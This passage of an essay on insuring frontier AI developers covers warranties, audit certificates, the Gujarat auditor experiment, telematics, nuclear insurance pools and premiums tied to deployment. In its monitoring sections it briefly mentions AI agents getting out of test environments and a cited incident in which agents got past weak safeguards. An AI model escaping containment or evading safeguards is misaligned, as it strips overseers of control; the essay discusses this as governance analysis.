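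Insurers also change their methods when they lose money. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led them to double or triple many customers' premiums. Some insurers' claims reportedly exceeded 130% of premiums, according to a Team Cymru podcast with Woods, who now works for the cyber insurer Coalition. Trout reports that insurers have since begun to scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly with help from cloud companies that already hold the data, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. These scans can reveal that a company has switched off a control it claims to have.

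Insurers need losses to make that kind of correction. Cyber insurers had thousands of claims to react to, and at least one still rebuilt its model largely by guesswork. An insurer that rewarded the wrong safety work at a frontier developer might collect premiums for years before a catastrophe revealed the mistake.

Trout's best argument is that large policies give an insurer good reason to study its customer closely, because a single accident could cost it a great deal. The cyber interviews provide a little support. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that insurers asked for investigators' reports on claims in the millions of dollars but not on smaller ones. Most of the cyber evidence comes from a market with many customers, so it may apply better to businesses that use AI than to the few frontier developers.

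Closer inspection would help only if it made a developer that spends money on looking safe less likely to pass the audit. In the worked example, the pass rate for such a developer would have to fall from 85% to 45%. Standard work would then pay at any discount above $33.3m, as it did before the developer could game the audit.

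## Can legal compliance and audited standards stand in for care?

An insurer that can't judge a developer's safety work could check whether the developer obeys a law or holds a certificate. Fire insurers have long done something similar. Private standards bodies write America's model fire codes, and CSIS argues that owners follow the codes mainly because otherwise they could not insure their buildings. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Most of the new laws and standards concern whether a company has certain procedures, which is easier to prove than whether its models are safe.

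### How a policy can use compliance

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a certificate, or charge it more. It can ask the developer to warrant, or promise, that it follows a standard, and the developer risks losing its cover if that is false. The policy can also let the insurer refuse a claim if the developer was breaking a listed rule when the accident happened.

Warranties often start as answers on an application form. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* reports that insurers now ask AI companies for evaluation results and records of how people supervise their systems. If the policy incorporates those answers, the insurer may be able to deny a claim because one was wrong. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps companies recover money from insurers, advises them to negotiate terms under which they lose cover only if someone knew an important statement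 was false.

Those terms protect an honest company from losing its cover over a clerical mistake, but they also give it less reason to check its own safeguards than a strict warranty would. If Anthropic had warranted that its bioweapon filters covered all traffic, the gap it missed for eleven months would have put its cover at risk under a strict warranty, while Halbreich's wording would have preserved the cover.

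Halbreich also points out that a risk manager can more easily confirm what rules a company has than whether staff follow them. Companies will naturally prefer to promise that they have rules rather than that staff follow them, but having rules gives an insurer much weaker evidence of care.

The threat of a refused claim can strongly deter a developer from skipping safety work. Suppose a developer has full cover that applies only if it does the standard safety work. Skipping the work saves $20m a year but leaves a 10% chance of a $1,000m accident for which the insurer may refuse to pay. The developer will do the work if the insurer can prove the breach after more than one accident in five, and the insurer needn't inspect anything until an accident happens. If the developer has only $300m to lose, the insurer must be able to prove the breach after more than two accidents in three.

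When an insurer refuses a claim, the victims can collect only what the developer has. A law that made insurance compulsory could avoid this by requiring the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

### Why a certificate is contractible

Unlike care, a certificate is easy to check in court. A judge can find out whether the developer held one on the day of the accident, who issued it and which models it covered.

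Ge and Zhu (2023) model this distinction in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*. In their model, a company sells software that diagnoses COVID-19, and its effort consists of collecting training data. The insurer knows how effort affects losses but cannot see the effort, so it can base the premium and the share of the loss it covers only on events it can observe and write into a contract.

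An insurer can also make the terms of a policy depend on whether a company holds a certificate. Holmstrom's informativeness principle implies that this helps only if careful companies are more likely to earn one. If any company could get a certificate by filling in forms, the insurer could still write it into the contract, but doing so would be useless.

### What the laws check

Some rules require procedures, such as a plan for responding to incidents. Others test outcomes, such as whether a model still helps an attacker once its safeguards are on. An insurer can verify procedures more cheaply, but outcomes are harder for a careless developer to fake.

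The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework describing their approach to safety, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law can expose a developer that breaks its promises, but because each developer writes its own framework, one that promised easy tests and ran them would comply. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

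The EU AI Act comes closer to testing outcomes. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them for serious risks, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which in most cases also calls for outside evaluators. An insurer could ask for copies of what a developer sends the European Commission.

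Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An insurer will learn more from these audits if the auditors can test models as well as read documents.

The White House accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An insurer could make that pledge binding by copying it into a policy, since courts enforce contracts.

California has also begun to regulate the auditors. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two bills. The first requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it had an audit under these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework the first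 in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), although Connecticut had already created a pilot for up to five such organisations that spring.

The other bill, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit an AI company's compliance with state law. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the rules, which an insurance policy can refer to. But the register only covers auditors, so an insurer would still have to read the audit to learn anything about the developer.

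### Private certificates and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. According to a glossary from Fini, a software vendor, it requires a documented management system with risk controls, and accredited auditors check that system. A developer with excellent documentation could meet the standard and still employ too few safety researchers.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, which set out to build insurance, audits and certification together. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC raised $15m from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

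The standard covers both procedures and outcomes. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, auditors such as BSI, a British standards company, check a customer's policies and controls, while other tests subject the agent itself to attacks. The voice company ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and that the resulting certificate made its insurance possible. AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months between annual audits, so a company can't pass once and then switch off its safeguards until the next audit.

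An insurer can learn a lot about common faults from thousands of tests. If an agent passed all 5,835 tests, and they were a fair sample of its normal work, the insurer could be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,950 conversations. The agent could still fail around 500 times in a million conversations. An insurer could price those failures if each one cost a refund, but not if one of them might cause a catastrophe.

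AIUC-1 is also less demanding about catastrophes. *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. If auditors accept documents alone, a frontier developer could meet this requirement without making an attack any harder. The consultancy also estimates that a company with existing AI governance could earn the certificate in five to ten weeks. That seems reasonable for a customer service agent, but it's very little time to examine how a developer trains and tests a frontier model.

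AIUC promotes the standard and arranges the insurance that certified companies buy. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, says in Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* that leading insurers offer AI cover to companies that earn the certificate. This arrangement could make the standard stricter, because those insurers lose money if it lets bad risks through, or more lenient, because a harder test would put off some of the companies AIUC needs to adopt it. Which pressure is stronger depends partly on how much AIUC itself loses when a certified agent causes harm.

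The table sets out which of these instruments might expose a frontier developer that was doing too little safety work.

| Instrument | What it checks | Who checks | Starting date | Could it reveal low effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Mostly outcomes: model tests and risk reduction | European Commission, often outside evaluators | August 2025 | Yes, if the tests are demanding |
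| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Procedures: the developer's own safety framework | State authorities | January 2026 and January 2027 | Only by exposing broken promises |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the audit's scope | Auditors | 2028 | Perhaps |
| California SB 813 | Risks of models in use | Approved verifiers that the developer hires | Criteria due by January 2028 | Yes, if developers volunteer |
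| California AB 1405 | The auditor's independence and conduct | State agency | January 2029 | Only indirectly |
| White House accord | Whatever the auditor agrees to examine | Independent auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | Perhaps, but nobody can enforce it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures | Accredited auditors | Already available | Rarely |
| AIUC-1 | Procedures, and outcomes for agents | Accredited auditors | 2025 | For common faults in agents |

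### Who chooses the auditor

SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier, provided the payment does not depend on the result. But the developer chooses its verifier, so a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they audit it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from working for the company for a year afterwards, but CalMatters' summary of the final version does not include that ban.

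Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares private verifiers hired by AI developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could take the securities they issued to whichever agency would rate them most generously, so the agencies competed by being lenient. A government could withdraw the licences of lenient verifiers, but Weil replies that it would need the expertise it lacked when it turned to private verifiers.

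The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants had needed a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than the required measurements usually cost, so some auditors probably skipped them.

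The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
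- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' own readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more violations under the new one, so attracting more honest auditors cannot explain all of the improvement.

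Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it by almost half, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe those readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst violations, so plants far above the limit had the most to gain from improving, even if they stayed above it.

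Gujarat has since adopted random assignment statewide, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment would work alone. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

An insurer could copy much of this system by assigning the evaluator, paying it a fixed fee and hiring someone else to repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test may be easier than in a factory, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Random assignment offers little protection if only two are available and one already works inside the company. The engineers in Gujarat could also measure pollution with standard instruments,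 while evaluators still disagree about how to test whether an AI model is dangerous.

Honest audits changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants. Honest audits of AI developers would also need consequences to change behaviour, such as a higher premium or a refusal to renew coverage.

Weil would have insurers do the verifying, since they would pay if they judged a developer too leniently. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that fire insurers backed when it began in 1894. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the tests remain rigorous because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. The same pressure could keep AIUC-1 rigorous about faults that harm an agent's buyers, but less so about faults that harm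 strangers.

Weil admits that if a catastrophe would be too large for an insurer to cover, the insurer has no more at stake in it than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and Weil argues that Congress could add an insurance requirement to it.

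### Does a standard become a ceiling?

Critics worry that developers will do what a certificate requires and then stop. Part of the problem is that visible work can displace hidden work, but a standard can limit care even if it displaces nothing. Suppose a certificate can verify only part of the standard safety work in the worked example. That part costs $8m a year and lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 8%. The rest costs $12m a year and lowers it from 8% to 5%.

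The table shows what the developer does under strict liability when the insurer can see nothing except the certificate.

| Arrangement | What the developer does | Chance of accident | Safety work plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, flat premium | No work | 10% | $100m |
| Full cover, certificate required | Certified part only | 8% | $88m |
| Certificate required, retention above $400m | All the standard work | 5% | $70m |
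| No insurance | All the standard work | 5% | $70m |
| Certificate removes liability | Certified part only | 8% | $88m |

Compared with a flat premium, the certificate saves $12m a year even though the developer does only what the certificate requires. The objection is therefore weak when the insurer would otherwise know nothing about the developer's safety effort. The insurer can also require the certificate and still leave the developer with a large retention, which gives the developer a reason to do the safety work that the certificate does not require.

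The objection is much stronger when a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil suits over certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the example, immunity would make an uninsured developer drop $12m of useful safety work, raising the chance of an accident from 5% to 8%. Weil likewise argues that immunity encourages only the work needed to qualify for it.

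The final version has no such immunity, but juries may still be reluctant to blame a developer with a good audit. In the example, the developer would keep doing all the standard work as long as courts held it liable after more than 40% of accidents. Below that, it would do only the certified part.

An insurer could reduce the ceiling effect by basing the premium on detailed audit results, not just on whether the developer passed. In Gujarat, penalties depended on how far a plant exceeded the legal limit, so the dirtiest plants cut their pollution even though few got down to the limit. A developer would similarly have a reason to keep improving after passing if each improvement lowered its premium.

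Frontier developers currently bear most catastrophic losses themselves, so for those losses they are closer to the table's uninsured developer than to one with a flat premium. If insurers offered full cover to any developer with a certificate, the developer in the example would become less careful.

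## Could insurers monitor developers as car and nuclear insurers monitor their customers?

A certificate shows what an auditor found on its last visit, but not how the developer has behaved since. Some insurers monitor their customers during the policy. Car insurers record how people drive, and nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect reactors.

### How car insurers monitor drivers

Telematics uses sensors to record how someone drives. Some cars now send the data straight to the insurer, while some drivers install a phone app instead, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*. A driver might save 30 or 40% with a good record and nothing with a bad one.

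*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies the first major programme of this kind in America. New customers could choose to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. It recorded how far they drove, how fast, how hard they braked and how often they drove at night. The insurer combined these measurements into one score. It told customers which habits affected the score, but not by how much, and warned them about bad habits by text message or a beep from the device.

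Drivers who volunteered to be monitored got an average of about 5% off their first premium, regardless of how they drove. Their driving score then determined a discount or surcharge on later premiums. The average was a 7% discount, which continued after monitoring ended.

Only about 10–20% of new customers completed the programme. About a quarter of those who started dropped out, nearly all during a two-month period when they could see their likely discount and leave without penalty. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked being monitored as much as losing $93. That figure covers the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the trouble of deciding whether to join.

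Monitoring did not become nearly universal among these drivers. In theory, an insurer could assume that anyone who refused it was dangerous and charge them more, until almost everyone agreed. But many safe drivers had other reasons to refuse, and customers facing a surcharge could have gone to a rival.

### Did monitoring make people drive more safely?

Monitored drivers might have fewer accidents because careful people volunteer, or because people drive more carefully when someone is watching. Jin and Vasserman separated these effects by following the volunteers after monitoring ended, using records for more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. If the volunteers had fewer accidents only because they were careful people, their claims should have stayed low.

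Car insurance customers who volunteered to be monitored made nine fewer claims per thousand drivers in the six-month term with the monitoring device than in later terms, a difference of 23%, after allowing for changes among unmonitored drivers. The device recorded their driving for an average of only 142 days, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full term would have reduced claims by about 30%.

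During that first term, the volunteers made 14 fewer claims per thousand than similar unmonitored drivers. About 64% of the gap came from changes in how they drove, and the rest came from their being safer drivers to begin with. Their scores also predicted claims over the next six months, when the best-scoring fifth had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more.

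This is strong evidence that the volunteers changed how they drove, because the study compares the same people at different times and finds no similar shift between the two groups in later terms. But people who knew they could drive more carefully had the most to gain from volunteering, so Jin and Vasserman think the effect on an average driver would probably be smaller. They also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of knowing that someone was watching.

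*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) used driving data instead of claims. According to the 2019 version of Jin and Vasserman's paper, it found that monitoring reduced several unsafe habits but not the amount people drove. Monitoring therefore seems to have increased care without reducing activity levels.

Once the insurer had set the discount, careful driving no longer increased it, and the volunteer drivers became less careful. An AI developer might likewise take more care during an outside evaluation than after it. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors last weeks or months, so an insurer that relied on one such assessment would have the same problem as a car insurer that removed its monitoring device.

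### How nuclear insurers inspect reactors

Nuclear accidents are too rare for insurers to learn much from claims, so they rely on engineers. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only insurance pool that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says its engineers follow a plant through design, construction and operation. They visit the site to collect information for setting premiums, and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful. ANI says they also review unusual events and planned changes to a plant.

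Trout, drawing on research by John Gudgel, reports that the inspections produce an "Engineering Rating Factor" that ANI uses to set each plant's premium. Insurers also study reactors that have not been built yet. In WTW's podcast about ANI's engineering reviews, *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), the broker's head of nuclear says such work "quietly determines whether projects move forward". WTW sells its services to nuclear developers, so it has a reason to stress how much insurers matter.

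American operators also buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, which means its customers own it. To buy a policy, an operator must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and gives their owners ratings, and NEIL uses the results to set premiums. According to the rating agency AM Best, NEIL also has a loss prevention department with both staff and contract engineers.

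Nobody has separated these insurers' effect on risk from the regulator's. ANI already insured the industry when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout believes ANI makes a serious effort to monitor its customers, but he concedes sceptics have a point. American plants became safer after the accident, but regulation also became tougher while the industry was setting up INPO and NEIL. Operators must carry liability cover, so researchers have no uninsured plants for comparison.

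INPO has also depended on the power of the nuclear regulator, the NRC. It once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. An insurer of AI developers would have no such regulator to call on unless the government created one.

### Monitoring businesses that use AI agents

An insurer could copy telematics most directly for businesses that use AI agents for jobs such as answering customers or paying invoices, because the software that runs an agent can record what the agent does. The table lists records that an insurer might use.

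| Record | What an insurer could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | What the agent did, and whether it broke any rules | The business may leave some systems out of the log |
| Permissions | How much damage the agent could do, for example by deleting files or sending money | Staff may widen the permissions after the insurer has checked them |
| Human approvals | Which actions need a person's consent, and how often people refuse | Staff may approve requests without reading them |
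| Incident rates | Mistakes, complaints and blocked actions per thousand tasks | A careful business may find and report more mistakes |

An insurer would learn more from the details of a log than from its totals. If an employee approved 500 payments in an hour, the log would contain 500 human approvals, but the insurer could reasonably suspect that nobody had read the payment requests.

AI agents should cause small losses often enough for an insurer to learn which records predict claims. As of late 2026, no insurer appears to have said publicly that it collects such records continuously, although some may do so privately. Beazley asks customers how they govern AI, and the AIUC-1 standard requires new technical tests every three months. Both are more like periodic inspections of a car than continuous monitoring by a device inside it.

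Even good records from every customer might not protect an AI insurer from a very large loss. Weil and colleagues point out that many applications could rely on a few developers' models and fail for the same reason. Car insurers do not normally expect a large share of their customers to crash on the same day. An AI insurer might notice a shared fault early by combining logs from many businesses, but it would still have to pay for the damage done before anyone fixed it.

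### What the logs miss at a developer

Customers' logs start after a developer has released its model. By then the developer has chosen how to train the model, decided which odd results to investigate and judged it safe to sell. A model could work well for millions of customers even if its developer had ignored a warning about a rare but catastrophic fault.

The developer's own logs start before release, because its staff are already using AI agents then. An insurer could use these logs to count near misses, such as an agent getting out of a test environment. Car insurers can use hard braking in a similar way, because drivers who brake hard often are more likely to crash, even though hard braking usually ends without a crash.

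Weil argues that largely the same precautions prevent ordinary insured losses and catastrophes: protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and watching what agents do. He cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got past weak safeguards. His argument is persuasive for agents that escape their limits, but weaker for a released model that helps someone build a weapon, since the developer might have contained that model perfectly during testing.

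An insurer also needs a record of accidents to test whether near misses predict them. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's data made roughly 190,000 liability claims, but frontier developers have no record of catastrophic accidents. A developer also controls its own logs and decides what counts as an escape. If near misses raised its premium, it would have a reason to define them narrowly.

Nuclear inspection is a closer model for frontier AI than telematics, because insurers in both fields have few customers and fear rare disasters. Weil notes that insurers formed pools to cover reactors in 1957, before any of those reactors had melted down. Trout concludes from several industries that insurers price known rare dangers fairly well but do badly with ones nobody has thought of, such as terrorism on the scale of the September 11 attacks.

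Nuclear engineers know a great deal about how a reactor core overheats and which equipment prevents it, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about how a model might cause a catastrophe. An inspector could therefore confirm that each of a developer's safeguards worked without knowing whether the developer needed others.

Weil would base premiums on the computing power used to train a model, its evaluation results and how widely the developer deploys it. The insurer would reassess the policy when the developer began a major training run, discovered abilities beyond those it had tested, or decided to let anyone download the model instead of offering it only through the company's own service. These reviews could cover some of the decisions that customers' logs don't record, provided the developer had to notify the insurer before acting. If the insurer learned only afterwards that the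 model had been released for download, it could raise the premium, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of experts

An AI agent's logs may contain customers' medical details or employees' private messages. A business could share less of this information by giving the insurer counts instead of transcripts, but the insurer would then find it harder to check the counts.

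Car insurance has had similar disputes. California bans the tracking technology, according to a legal study that InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings* summarises. The study concludes that the benefits of tracking far outweigh the harm to privacy. Hill (2024), a New York Times reporter, found that insurers could obtain driving scores that the drivers themselves had trouble seeing. An AI insurer might similarly get records from the company that supplies an agent. Customers would find these records harder to falsify, but they would have good reason to object if nobody had asked their permission.

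An insurer that monitors its customers has a reason to hide the results from its rivals. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of Jin and Vasserman's study, explains that the car insurer could undercut its rivals' prices for safe drivers and still make a larger profit on them, because only it knew their scores. Jin and Vasserman calculate that forcing the insurer to share the scores would leave drivers worse off, because it would then do less to recruit volunteers for monitoring. An insurer that paid for a long inspection of an AI developer would have the same reason for secrecy. But secrecy could be dangerous if the inspectors found a fault that other developers might share.

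Expert inspectors are also expensive. Suppose a team of ten costs $10m a year. If the insurer covers only $50m of the $1,000m accident, standard safety work reduces its expected claims by $2.5m a year, much less than the team costs. If it covers the whole accident, it can afford the team, because it saves almost $30m a year even after giving the developer a discount large enough to persuade it to do the work. Trout says people in the insurance industry told him that policies with limits above about $100m get disproportionate attention.

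### Trout's proposal for a specialised insurer

Trout wants the law to require a few frontier developers to buy very large policies for specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover perhaps $2bn or more and could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents. Developers could not use captive insurers, and their insurer would need a high financial-strength rating.

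Trout expects ordinary insurers to offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover at most, for a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the limit. They would probably refuse to cover more than $500m. A mandate could then stop AI development. Trout does not want that, so he proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. If the developers could not agree on one, the government would make insurers provide the cover jointly, much as ANI's members do.

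Trout expects a mutual to monitor developers better. It would have only a few huge policies and nothing else to insure, so it could not wait for claims before studying the risk. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators do with their industry's safety programmes. Because it would probably be the only insurer in its market, rivals could not profit from safety research it had paid for. He cites a study of housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. He thinks a law requiring many AI companies to buy $100m policies for all sorts of harm would achieve little, because competing insurers would inspect lightly and wait for claims.

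The members of a mutual would also have a reason to watch each other. Suppose five developers form a mutual that covers the full $1,000m cost of an accident and splits it equally among them. A developer that skips standard safety work saves $20m a year, while its share of expected claims rises by only $10m and the other four pay another $40m between them. If all five do the work, each spends an average of $70m a year on safety work and claims, compared with $100m if none does. The mutual therefore makes each developer less careful if nobody checks, but it also gives the others a strong reason to insist on checks.

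Sharing the cost of accidents may not be enough to make companies police each other. Since 1975, American law has made reactor operators share the cost of a large accident at any of their plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, each reactor's share can now reach $158m. Trout points out that the operators did not organise to police each other until after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He thinks paying premiums in advance makes the shared risk harder to ignore.

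He also takes the history as a sign that mutuals such as NEIL monitor better than investor-owned insurers. The comparison is weak because NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, while ANI covers harm to other people. An AI developer may have less reason to protect strangers than an operator has to protect its own reactor.

Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if more people saw insurance as a way to govern AI. However, two nonprofits, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supported his research. The mutual he proposes would belong to the developers, so his proposal is not simply a plan to sell AIUC's product.

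Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could judge how risky each developer is. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but replies that a government agency would struggle too. An insurer could also refuse cover to a developer that lacked a particular safeguard, without having to put a price on it. That would work for known safeguards, but would not address dangers nobody has recognised.

Another objection is that a successful private regulator could leave the government without expertise of its own. Trout replies that private and public regulation can strengthen each other. The nuclear case supports him, because INPO could threaten to involve the NRC. That case also suggests that a mutual would need the backing of a capable government regulator.

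Trout acknowledges that if courts judge negligence by industry practice, a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by keeping every developer's standards low. He therefore prefers strict liability.

A mutual of frontier developers would also have to manage its members' rivalry. Most American electric utilities in 1979 served separate areas and did not compete for the same customers, so their engineers could inspect each other's plants with little risk of losing business. Frontier developers compete for customers, staff and new methods. A company might not trust a rival's engineer to examine an unreleased model, or might use its vote in the mutual to delay a rival's release. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem, but the mutual would lose some of the inside expertise that Trout hopes members would provide.

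## Do premiums reflect how widely and how fast models are deployed?

A developer can make an accident more likely by serving more customers, even if it is just as careful as before, or by releasing a model sooner. Insurers mostly base technology companies' premiums on their size, so a developer that grows eventually pays more, but one that releases a model sooner may pay little extra.

### Why careful injurers do too much

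Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, imagines drivers who always take due care but still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for those accidents, so they consider only their own enjoyment, not the risk to pedestrians, when deciding how far to drive. Under strict liability they pay for the injuries, so they make a trip only if it is worth more to them than the damages they can expect to owe.

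Under negligence, careful taxi firms pay no damages, so competition keeps fares down to the cost of running the cabs. At those fares people take too many taxi trips, which causes more accidents. Under strict liability, the firms add expected damages to their fares, and some passengers stop taking taxis. Similarly, a careful AI developer under negligence can set prices that leave out the harm its models still do to strangers.

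Shavell finds that a negligence rule works better when the victims are customers who understand the risk. Diners who know how often careful restaurants cause food poisoning will consider that risk when deciding whether to buy a meal. Strangers hurt by an AI model never chose to buy it, so their losses don't affect demand in this way.

In his 2005 survey, Shavell gives the result as a formula. Let z be the amount of activity and b(z) the injurer's benefit from it. Each unit of activity costs x in care and has a chance p(x) of causing harm H. The injurer should expand until the benefit of one more unit, b′(z), equals x + p(x)H, and does so under strict liability. Under negligence, the injurer ignores the harm and expands until b′(z) = x.

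Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligent. Shavell suggests they may avoid this because they would struggle to determine both the right amount of activity and the actual amount. A developer's records would show how many people used its model, but a judge would still have to decide what number was appropriate.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for generally reserving strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. An AI model might not qualify for strict liability because so many people use it, even though negligence liability fails to control heavy use.

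### When the premium is fixed for the year

Insurance can stop strict liability from limiting how much a developer deploys its model. Suppose a developer doing standard safety work buys a year's full cover for a fair premium of $50m. During the year it signs up enough extra customers to double the planned use of its model. The expansion earns it $30m but raises the chance of an accident from 5% to 10%. Expected harm rises by $50m, which is $20m more than the developer gains. The developer still expands because its premium is already fixed.

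The table compares this policy with other arrangements, assuming that the safety work still costs $20m.

| Arrangement | What the expansion costs the developer | Does it expand? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $50m | No |
| Clear negligence rule, no insurance | $0 | Yes |
| Strict liability, full cover, fixed premium | $0 | Yes |
| Strict liability, full cover, premium based on actual use | $50m | No |
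| Strict liability, $500m retention, fixed premium | $25m | Yes |

A retention of $500m is enough to make the developer do the safety work, but the retention would have to exceed $600m to stop the expansion. Under a clear negligence rule, an insurer can't stop the expansion by charging for use, because the fair premium for a careful developer is zero however many customers it has.

If the expansion adds the equivalent of ten million users for a year, each new user brings the developer $3 and causes $5 of expected harm. The developer would turn down the expansion if its insurer charged $5 for each new user. It might welcome that charge as a way to commit itself not to expand. Otherwise, an insurer that foresaw the expansion would demand $100m at the start of the year, and the developer's total cost would be $90m after subtracting its $30m gain. With the commitment, its total cost would be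 $70m.

Annual renewal corrects the premium only slowly. If an insurer bases premiums on last year's use, a developer that doubles its business every year always pays half the fair premium. The insurer could raise its rates to allow for growth, but customers that grew more slowly would then pay too much.

### Charging drivers by the mile

Car insurance premiums have long reflected mileage only loosely. Edlin (2002), in *Per-Mile Premiums for Auto Insurance*, reports that State Farm gave a 15% discount in most places to drivers who expected to drive less than 7,500 miles a year. American drivers below that threshold averaged 3,600 miles and those above it averaged 13,000, so the discount was small compared with the difference in driving. Drivers who underestimated their mileage also kept the same cover.

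Edlin proposes setting each driver's insurance premium by multiplying the miles they drive by a rate that depends on things like age, area and driving record. Insured accidents cost about 4 cents a mile on average, so drivers would face a charge equivalent to a 70% rise in the price of petrol. He estimates that Americans would drive 9.2–9.5% less and that insured accident costs would fall by $14–17bn a year. After subtracting the value of the trips people would give up, the gain would be $9.8–12.7bn, or $58–75 per insured vehicle. These figures come from a simulation, and Edlin warns that they rely on very uncertain estimates of how drivers respond to prices.

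He also explains why insurers had not made the change. Most crashes between two cars would not happen if either car had stayed home, so when one insurer's customers drive less, its rivals pay fewer claims too. An insurer that switched alone would gain only about $31 per vehicle for itself and its customers, which might not cover the cost of checking mileage. In *The Accident Externality from Driving*, Edlin and Karaca Mandic (2006) later estimated that a typical additional driver in California raises other drivers' insurance costs by $1,725–3,239 a year, although the effect appears quite small in states with little traffic.

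Trout thinks insurers can influence activity levels more easily than care. Car mileage is an exception, since insurers mostly didn't charge by the mile even though anyone can read an odometer. Their reasons should matter less for a frontier developer, because checking its usage records would cost very little compared with a $50m premium.

It is harder to know how much the risk rises with use. Studies that Edlin cites imply that doubling a driver's mileage raises their accidents by 27% to 89%, though he thinks the studies probably underestimate the effect. If doubling deployment raised the developer's risk by only 27%, expected harm would rise by about $14m. The $30m expansion would then be worthwhile, but a charge of $5 per user would prevent it.

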